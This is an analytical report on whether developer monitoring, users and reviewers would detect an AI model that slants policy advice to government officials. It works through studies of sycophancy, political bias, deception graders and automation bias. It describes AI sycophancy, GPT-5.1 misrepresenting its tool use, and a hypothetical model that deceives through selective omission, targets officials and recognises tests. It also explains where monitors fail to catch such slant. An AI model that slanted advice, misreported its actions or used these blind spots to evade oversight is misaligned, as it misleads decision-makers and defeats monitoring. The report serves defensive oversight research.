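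EFS could probably do more than it does. Exame reports that its stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers, and the software already compares conversations over time. Anthropic could in principle add a search for advice that changes with the seniority of the person asking, without letting its staff read the conversations. The customer would get the alert, and Anthropic would get a category label. But the search would still compare people within one firm, so if Claude gave every haulage company in the country the same bad advice about diesel, each firm's records would look consistent.

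## Would existing monitoring notice an AI that slants its advice?

Existing monitoring would probably miss slanted advice unless the slant was blatant or reached a great many consumers. Even a reviewer with every log could read a slanted answer without finding a false sentence, because the slant comes from which facts the model picked, stressed or left out. Developers have begun to check large numbers of consumer conversations for faults in the model as well as for misuse. They have found problems, mostly flattery and false claims, but these checks don't cover conversations from officials' work accounts.

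### A briefing with two missing costs

Suppose a finance minister's adviser uploads a departmental paper on fuel prices and asks a model for a one-page briefing on three options. In this invented example, the paper lists two advantages and two disadvantages for each option, twelve facts in all. The briefing includes all six advantages.

| Option | Costs in the paper | Costs in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
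| Cut fuel tax for everyone | Loses £3 billion a year; most of the money goes to better-off households | Neither |
| Pay a rebate to low-income drivers | Takes six months to set up; many eligible people won't apply | Both |
| Leave the tax alone | Pump prices stay high; hauliers raise their charges | Both |

Every statement in the briefing is true, and the tax cut looks like the obvious choice. A careful reader might notice that the briefing lists no drawbacks for it. The slant would be harder to notice if the briefing included a trivial drawback, such as the need to update some forms. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, calls leaving out the costs "omission". Including only a trivial drawback would be closer to "pragmatic distortion", which means using true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis.

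Omission alone is weak evidence of slant, since a one-page briefing has to leave out most of what its author knows. Under the grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model acting as judge should not count benign omission as deception, nor arguing for a position without fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. These rules are sensible, because without them the judge would flag nearly every summary, but they also mean a slanted briefing can pass as an ordinary short one.

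To tell the two apart, a reviewer would need something to compare the briefing with:

- The source paper shows what the model had in front of it. This may be hard to get if the system keeps uploads as briefly as the US Treasury's does.
- The adviser's request shows what she wanted. If she asked for the best case for a tax cut, a one-sided answer is correct.
- Answers to the same request from other people show whether the omission depends on who is asking. The reviewer would need several from each person, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
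- A briefing by an independent expert shows what a fair answer would contain. It matters most when the official typed her question from memory and there is no source paper.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, automated the comparison with the source. One model breaks the source into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another scores the answer's treatment of each fact from 0 to 1 on four kinds of manipulation: leaving it out, distorting it, changing the subject and obscuring its meaning. The system averages the four scores for each fact and combines the facts into an index:

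index = sum of (weight × average score) ÷ sum of weights

In the fuel-tax paper, suppose six facts have weight 3 and six have weight 2, so the weights total 30. The two missing costs are both decisive. Each scores 1 for omission and 0 for the other three kinds, for an average of 0.25.

- Slanted briefing: 2 facts × 3 × 0.25 ÷ 30 = 0.05
- Honest briefing that drops three facts of weight 2: 3 facts × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 30 = 0.05

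The two briefings get the same score, unless the scoring model also marks the slanted one for changing the subject, which would make the scores differ slightly. In either case, the index has no term for direction, so the score doesn't reflect that both omissions help the same option.

The method still did well on 600 single-reply scenarios, many of which pressured the model to mislead. Its AUROC was 0.935, meaning a randomly chosen deceptive reply would score above a randomly chosen honest one 93.5 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). Asking a model whether each reply was deceptive gave 0.899. On longer dialogues, Cai and colleagues' method scored 0.654, while simply asking gave 0.399, which is worse than guessing. There were only 47 of those dialogues, so the exact figures are uncertain. Performance on the single replies fell most when the researchers removed the check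 for false or distorted facts, and a carefully slanted briefing wouldn't contain any such facts.

### What Anthropic found in consumer chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of this sort of harm in consumer conversations. It examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values.

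A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

| Category | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe |
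|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. The combined rate for moderate and severe cases was much higher in some subjects. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent for society and culture, which would probably include a citizen's question about fuel tax. The rate for software development was below 1 per cent.

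The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, the user appeared to have done something they hadn't really wanted to do, often sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

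Slanted advice could fall under moderate reality distortion, whose definition includes giving "biased information". But the distortion the researchers found was mostly Claude agreeing with what users already believed, or expressing certainty about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. The typical user asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. A model that steered the citizen toward a tax cut she hadn't thought of would look quite different. The classifier would also have only her one conversation as evidence.

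The measurements are also rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, that standard treats "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The first screen lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers say the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

Anthropic followed this with a narrower study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled 1 million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. It was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answer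 and 9 per cent when they didn't.

Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to write training scenarios about relationships. In a test that started from real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The company says it can't be sure how much of this came from the new training. Even so, the case shows that monitoring can work from start to finish for sycophancy in consumer chats, because the conversations were recorded, a classifier checked them for sycophancy, and the developer changed the model as a result.

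This study would have excluded a minister's question, though, because Anthropic kept only decisions about people's personal lives and left out requests for facts or general opinions. "Should I cut fuel tax?" is worded like the questions Anthropic kept, but it isn't about the minister's personal life. Anthropic also says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### OpenAI's tests on real traffic

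OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures five forms of political bias. One of them, asymmetric coverage, resembles slanted advice. It means stressing one view or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side. OpenAI notes that this can happen "even when individual facts are correct".

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, asking about each topic in five ways that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. It also wrote reference answers, which helped it check the scores given by the grader, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI therefore had something to compare the models' replies with. The models stayed close to neutral on ordinary questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms of bias.

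OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. This is reassuring, but the estimate covers all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 200 concerned politics (an invented figure), that rate could be as high as 2 per cent. The test also excluded web search, where a model's choice of sources could easily tilt an answer.

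OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to test a new model on real conversations before release. OpenAI takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations with several models, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. The method would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search.

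For advice to officials, it has three important limits:

- The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the US Treasury's are presumably absent.
- OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that is 13,000 messages. So 13,000 officials could each get one slanted answer a day and the total would be at the edge of what the method can measure.
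- It regenerates one reply at a time, so it would miss a model that led someone to a conclusion over ten.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 of the categories OpenAI tracks, and none of them is slanted advice. Eleven are disallowed content, such as violence and hate. The other eight concern conduct such as fabricating facts, lying about tools and concealing uncertainty. OpenAI already has a grader for asymmetric coverage and could add it as a category, but these posts don't mention plans to do so.

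### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a fault that a developer's tests missed and public use revealed. The update made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company launched it anyway.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' positive response and launched the update.

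That response may have contributed to the problem, because the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the signal probably helped make the model more agreeable.

The correction was fast:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
- Sunday, April 27: after two days of watching early use, internal signals and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation.
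- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile, people were posting examples online. Fortune described a screenshot in which someone told ChatGPT they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot answered with enthusiastic encouragement. OpenAI doesn't say how much these posts influenced its decision compared with its own data, but people complained publicly within days and correctly identified the fault.

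A small group of officials won't produce public complaints the way consumers do. Suppose one user in 100,000 complains publicly about a fault. A product with a billion users would then produce 10,000 complaints, while twenty ministries with 5,000 staff each would together produce one on average. Officials also can't post a screenshot of a confidential briefing and ask whether anyone else's looks odd. They can report a bad answer internally, as users of GSA's system can, but the person who receives a single report won't know whether it is part of a pattern.

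However, the episode is weak evidence that public complaint would catch slanted advice even among consumers. People complained because the flattery was ridiculous and began suddenly, so they could compare the new ChatGPT with last week's. OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, but that milder sycophancy hadn't forced it to withdraw anything. If a model had favored fuel-tax cuts since its launch, users would have no earlier behavior to compare it with.

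Users may prefer the faulty answers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average for conversations where people had acted and often said they regretted it. A minister who never learns what the briefing left out has no reason to regret anything, so her feedback would not reveal the omission and might even favor the briefing.

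OpenAI promised afterwards to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. That should make a repeat less likely, but a sycophancy test won't detect a slant that runs against what the user wants to hear.

### Does a clean consumer record cover officials?

Monitoring of consumer conversations covers general faults in advice to officials fairly well. If ChatGPT flatters a shop owner, it will probably flatter a prime minister who consults the same version, and fixing the fault for one fixes it for both. This inference fails if the model behaves differently toward officials.

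A fault concentrated in a small group of users can look minor in overall figures, as a harmless case at OpenAI shows. After the company released GPT-5.1, a safety researcher noticed the model mentioning goblins and asked for the word to be included in a check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent, which didn't look especially alarming at the time, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. A later investigation traced much of the increase to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this setting produced 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per reply about 78 times that of all other replies. Slanted advice to ministers and their advisers would be harder to detect, because they make up far less than 2.5 per cent of users and software can count a word much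 more easily than it can identify missing arguments.

There is some evidence that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier research that put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. All three models were less accurate, and withheld information more often, when the biography suggested weak English, little education or an origin outside the US. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that the accuracy of a newer model, Llama 3.3, also varied when the same question came with different stated identities.

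These models are fairly old, the tests measured accuracy rather than slant, and nothing suggests that the models treated people differently on purpose. A minister would presumably come across as educated, so this bias might even give her better answers. Still, the results show that a stated identity can change the substance of an answer, so averages over all users are unreliable for any one group. OpenAI's political test supports the same conclusion, since the models became more biased when questions were worded in a more charged way.

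A developer could test for this by pretending to be a minister, but the model might recognise the test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, says models' growing ability to spot such tests complicated its results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the outcomes of alignment tests. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment when it examined the model before release, but doubted how much this proved because the model so often said it was being tested.

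Models are less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. When OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to judge whether exchanges came from a test, it classified 5.4 per cent of real traffic, 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic and almost all of the traditional tests as tests. The traditional tests included artificial coding exercises, so a carefully written conversation with a minister might be harder to recognise. But the most reliable evidence about how a model treats officials would come from their own conversations, which the developer often can't read.

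Some invented probabilities show how much evidence a clean consumer record provides. Suppose a defender initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model slants its advice to everyone and a 1 per cent chance that it slants advice only to officials. Suppose also that a review of consumer conversations finds no slant, and that such a review would catch the general slant nine times out of ten but could never catch the targeted one.

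| Possibility | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Slants advice to everyone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Slants advice only to officials | 1% | 1.0% |
| Doesn't slant advice | 98% | 98.9% |

The chance that officials are getting slanted advice falls only from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of what remains is the targeted kind. If the defender had started out thinking the targeted kind ten times less likely, the final figure would be 0.2 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. One decent reason to think it less likely is that a model that steered only officials would have to recognise them reliably. The value of consumer monitoring to a ministry therefore depends heavily on how likely the defender thinks a targeted slant is, and consumer monitoring can't settle that.

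Officials also ask about different things than consumers do, and Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest how badly findings can transfer between kinds of use. They replayed about 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024 with recent models, and the fault rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of those in OpenAI's private traffic. But for six categories tied to work with tools and long tasks, which the old chats mostly lacked, the errors in these estimates were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Briefing a minister from departmental papers is also rare in consumer chats, so a developer should expect its consumer figures to be least reliable there, even if the model treats everyone alike.

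To help find out whether an AI advises officials differently, a developer could take real consumer questions about policy, add one sentence saying that the user is a minister, and compare the new answers with the originals. This wouldn't require any government's logs. However, the added sentence might make some conversations look like tests, and the developer would still need a grader that can detect what an answer leaves out.

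## Would the person taking the advice notice?

A minister would probably not notice slanted advice from the conversation alone, unless she already held a confident and correct view or someone else checked the answer. In practice, official policies often rely on the user to monitor the advice. For example, GSA instructs staff to review USAi's output.

Several experiments measure how well people notice flawed advice. Most use wrong advice, which should be easier to spot than advice that is true but one-sided.

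### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which about 930 people took advice on questions with a known answer, mostly in physics, probability and logic. Each person answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

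The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. The fifth question tested whether people had learned how much to trust it.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how often the students who talked with the model gave up their correct answer.

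| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that had been right, though that gap could be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded people 89 per cent of the time on a final question they felt unsure about.

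A minister rarely gets feedback this clear. If she cuts fuel tax and inflation falls six months later, cheaper oil may be the reason, and she won't find out what a rebate would have achieved. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that feedback on financial or career advice often comes late, and that some political questions never get a decisive answer.

The students did resist some of the errors. On the first four questions, in conversations without feedback, 81 per cent of the students who disagreed with the model switched to its answer when it was right, and 48 per cent did when it was wrong. But resisting these errors didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser by the fifth question. An official might likewise correct a bad figure in one briefing and trust the next briefing just as much.

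People also struggled to tell why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. This could weaken the last step of monitoring, acting on an alarm. An official who thinks the model made a mistake will probably just correct the text, while one who suspects deception might report it.

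People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, although very few claimed advanced knowledge. People who said they liked thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better.

The researchers told people that the adviser might be wrong and to "think critically about the information", which is roughly what GSA tells its staff. Every group received this instruction, so its effect can't be measured. It may have helped a little, but it evidently wasn't enough.

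Ministers may be harder to persuade than these students, who earned nothing for a right answer and were solving physics puzzles, which few people feel strongly about. On the other hand, the model usually made false statements when it argued for a wrong answer, and people had a chance to notice them. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so the experiments barely tested advice that is slanted without being false.

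Slant appears to be hard to recognise. When two of the researchers separately marked transcripts for misleading statements, they agreed less than on any other category, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. An official reading a briefing quickly would probably do worse.

### Advice that flatters

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included investments, donations and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation.

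People first said which way they were leaning. Before each final choice, they chatted with an ordinary AI model, with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, or with neither.

About 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary model raised supported the user's first leaning. Yet compared with no chat, the chats on average narrowed the gap in choices between people who had started with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

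Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that the chats would push people further apart. But even the more sycophantic model narrowed the gap, although by less than the ordinary one.

The likely explanation is that the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery. A one-sided answer can still leave someone better informed if it raises a point she hadn't considered. People also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. This is some evidence against the worry, based on Anthropic's ratings data, that users reward answers that distort their views.

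The result doesn't show that people would resist a model with a goal of its own, however. Depolarisation measures only the gap between two groups, and a model that pushed everyone toward a tax cut could also narrow it. Suppose people rate their support for the cut from 0 to 100. With some invented numbers, the average ratings might be:

| | No chat | Balanced advice | Advice slanted toward the cut |
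|---|---|---|---|
| People who first leaned toward the cut | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| People who first leaned against it | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Gap | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Both kinds of advice narrow the gap by 10 points. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the real chats mostly helped people, but the researchers hadn't given either model an outcome to promote.

### Warning people first

A short warning seems to help people resist political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a language model tried to change each person's view on housing policy or another political topic. Some people first read a warning that models can have motives, that someone can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

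That describes slanted advice quite well. It also goes further than the instruction from Jones and colleagues, because it includes the possibility that the model has a motive as well as making mistakes.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48 per cent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. The absolute benefit was small because the persuasion itself was modest. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

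In the second experiment, some people were also told which way the model would argue. This worked no better than the general warning. That is convenient for defenders, who usually won't know which way a model is slanted.

General trust in AI didn't fall significantly. But Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warned people also resist persuasion that would have helped them. If the warning led the minister to discount a model's correct statement that most of the money from a fuel-tax cut would go to better-off households, it would have made her decision worse.

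Each person also read the warning just before a conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them. An official who saw the same banner every morning, above mostly honest answers, would probably stop reading it. A department might do better to show the warning only when someone asks for a recommendation, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Professionals in their own field

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

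Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice, in public-sector decisions. In their first experiment, participants who saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

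In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers similarly trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. So an official may be fairly good at noticing a slant that runs against her instincts but poor at noticing one that agrees with them. If the minister already wants to cut fuel tax, for example, she is unlikely to look hard for costs that the advice left out.

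These systems produced predictions and recommendations, whereas a chatbot can argue back. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded people 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a one-line hint. In the fourth, a language model succeeded 83 per cent of the time and humans 65 per cent. But the human advisers were other online participants with no special knowledge, so this doesn't show that a minister would prefer a chatbot to her chief economist.

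The best recent evidence on trained professionals comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

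In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are based on all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

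Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which matters because a reader who distrusts everything is also a poor monitor. This measure counts people who didn't switch to the AI's answer, so it may include some who were confident in their first answer.

The cadets may have done better because of their military training, but the comparison can't establish this because they also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The task was also unusually easy to check, because an aircraft's wing either tapers or doesn't. A minister reading a briefing has no guide that shows what a fair one contains.

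Seniority alone doesn't seem to protect people from being misled by AI advice. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked to their peers, and everyone made a new forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

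Only this experiment tested executives, and none of the experiments tested ministers. It covered forecasts of one company's share price and ordinary errors of judgement, rather than advice meant to steer anyone. It shows that experienced people can become more confident as their answers get worse, which is a reason to doubt that they would reliably spot a problem.

There is decent reason to think volunteers show more automation bias than officials would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the answers and often wanted to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

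Results from volunteers probably exaggerate how easily a tax economist would accept a mistake about tax. They may be a better guide to how a minister handles the many subjects outside her own field. Peter Kyle used ChatGPT for such subjects, where he was least able to check the answers.

### The people around a minister

Unlike most volunteers in these experiments, a minister doesn't usually decide alone. If an AI briefing left out the £3 billion annual cost of a fuel-tax cut, the officials who prepare the budget would still have to find the money. Opposition politicians would probably point out that better-off households gain most. Her department's economists may have argued for a rebate for years.

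These people know the subject, and some of them would like to prove her wrong. They can also give her some of the feedback the students needed, though it may come late and she may distrust their motives. The executives' improvement after talking to peers is slight evidence that other people help.

This scrutiny works best on public decisions. If the model's advice convinces the minister early on that a rebate is unworkable, she may never ask anyone to estimate its cost, and her opponents can't attack a comparison they haven't seen. Decisions on classified matters also have fewer outside critics.

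Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An adviser may decide that a briefing looks fine if checking it properly would mean rereading a 40-page departmental paper at eleven at night.

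Ministers also delegate reading, and their staff may use the same model. An adviser might paste the briefing into it and ask whether the briefing is balanced. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose three people check a briefing and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the missing costs:

- If all three work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.
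- If two of them rely on the same model's summary, and therefore notice or miss the costs together, it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.
- If all three rely on that summary, it is 30 per cent.

A department can therefore lose much of the benefit of extra reviewers without reducing their number. To counter this, an official can list the main costs and benefits of each option before she sees the model's answer. None of these experiments tested this on ministers' staff, but it fits the research Kahn and colleagues cite, which found that tools reduce automation bias best when they prompt users to verify the output independently.

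Consumers have fewer checks on each decision. A citizen who asks whether to buy a diesel car before the budget may not consult anyone else, and no civil servant will review her choice. But she can compare answers with other people in public, as ChatGPT users did after the GPT-4o update.

An official with a confidential briefing can't tell on her own whether her colleagues are getting different advice from the model, because she normally sees only her own conversations. If she got advice that a rebate was unworkable and a colleague got advice that it was the best option, neither would know about the conflict unless they happened to discuss it.

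## Where does a limited amount of review catch the most?

If a model slants its advice to officials much more often than to anyone else, a reviewer will catch more per transcript by reading officials' conversations. If it slants its advice to everyone equally often, consumer conversations are the better place to look, because there are many more of them. The inputs to the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

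### The chance of a catch

Suppose people hold N conversations with a model, and a share p of those conversations contain slanted advice. Reviewers read a randomly chosen share f, and a reviewer who reads a slanted conversation spots the slant with probability s. Each conversation then produces a catch with probability p × f × s. There is no catch at all only if every one of the N conversations slips through, so:

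chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − pfs)^N

The expected number of catches is N × p × f × s. The table compares reading a small group of officials' conversations in full with reading a small fraction of the conversations on a huge consumer product.

| | Officials | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 1,000 a month | 1 billion a day |
| Slanted share (p) | 1% | One in a million |
| Reviewed share (f) | 100% | One in 10,000 |
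| Chance that a review spots the slant (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviews in 30 days | 1,000 | 3 million |
| Expected catches in 30 days | 5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one catch | 99% | 78% |
| False alarms, at a false alarm rate of 1% | About 10 | About 30,000 |

A billion conversations a day is about twice the earlier estimate for ChatGPT in June 2025. At five minutes a transcript and six hours of reading a day, one person could read the officials' conversations in 14 days. Reading the consumer sample would take nearly 1,400 people working every day of the month, and they would expect less than a third as many catches.

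About one in three alarms on officials' transcripts would be real, compared with one in 20,000 on consumer transcripts. A single slanted transcript is weak evidence, so a developer might want several before changing a model. If it wanted three real cases, the officials' reviewer would have an 88 per cent chance of finding them within the month, compared with 19 per cent for the consumer team.

These results depend on the assumption that slanted advice is 10,000 times more common among officials. The expected number of catches per transcript is p × s, however many conversations there are to choose from. If p is the same in both places, the ranking reverses:

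| Slanted share in both places | Catches among officials in 30 days | Catches among consumers in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 15,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.05 | 150 |
| One in a million | 0.0005 | 1.5 |

In the bottom row, the officials' reviewer would wait an average of 2,000 months, or about 167 years, for a catch. The consumer team does better only because it reads 3,000 times as many transcripts. With just 1,000 reviews, a defender would expect the same number of catches in either place.

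The formula also assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the slant, which may be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that reviewers can always recognise this kind of slant, and otherwise they never can. The average value of s is still 0.5, but the chance of catching at least one case among the officials falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. Reading more wouldn't raise that chance, but using a different kind of reviewer might.

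Persuasive writing could create this sort of blind spot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up. Those people were chatting rather than checking claims, so a reviewer with time to look things up should do better. A reviewer who only reads the transcript might not do much better.

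### What large numbers can show

Another advantage of consumer conversations is that a developer can look for a pattern without judging any single answer to be slanted. Suppose a model used to recommend a fuel-tax cut in 50 per cent of the conversations where someone asked about one, and a new version recommends it in 52 per cent. Nobody could detect this change from a single transcript, since the old version already recommended a cut half the time.

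The standard calculation for comparing two percentages gives the number of conversations needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of recommendation. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test would give a false positive one time in twenty if the rates were equal. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 per cent. For rates of 50 and 52 per cent, n is about 9,800.

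An adviser who asked the model for 20 such recommendations a day would take 490 days to produce that many, and the new version might be obsolete by then. Detecting a larger shift takes far fewer conversations, because doubling the shift cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

| Shift in recommendations | Conversations needed per group | Time for one adviser at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 490 days |
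| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 78 days |
| 50% to 60% | 390 | 19 days |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 5 days |

An official's own logs could reveal a crude slant fairly quickly but would be nearly useless for detecting a subtle one. If a consumer product had a billion conversations a day and one in 10,000 concerned fuel tax, the developer would have enough conversations for both groups in about five hours.

Departments could narrow the gap by pooling their records. Fifty advisers asking 20 questions a day would reach 9,800 conversations in ten days. Comparing officials' answers with a well-measured consumer baseline would also help, because only the officials' conversations would need to be collected, and about 4,900 would be enough. In practice, though, the advisers would ask about different things, and it would be hard to say which questions were comparable.

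The software that labels each answer will also make mistakes. If it mislabelled 10 per cent of answers at random, a real shift of two percentage points would look like 1.6, and the number of answers needed to detect it would rise from 9,800 to about 15,300 per group.

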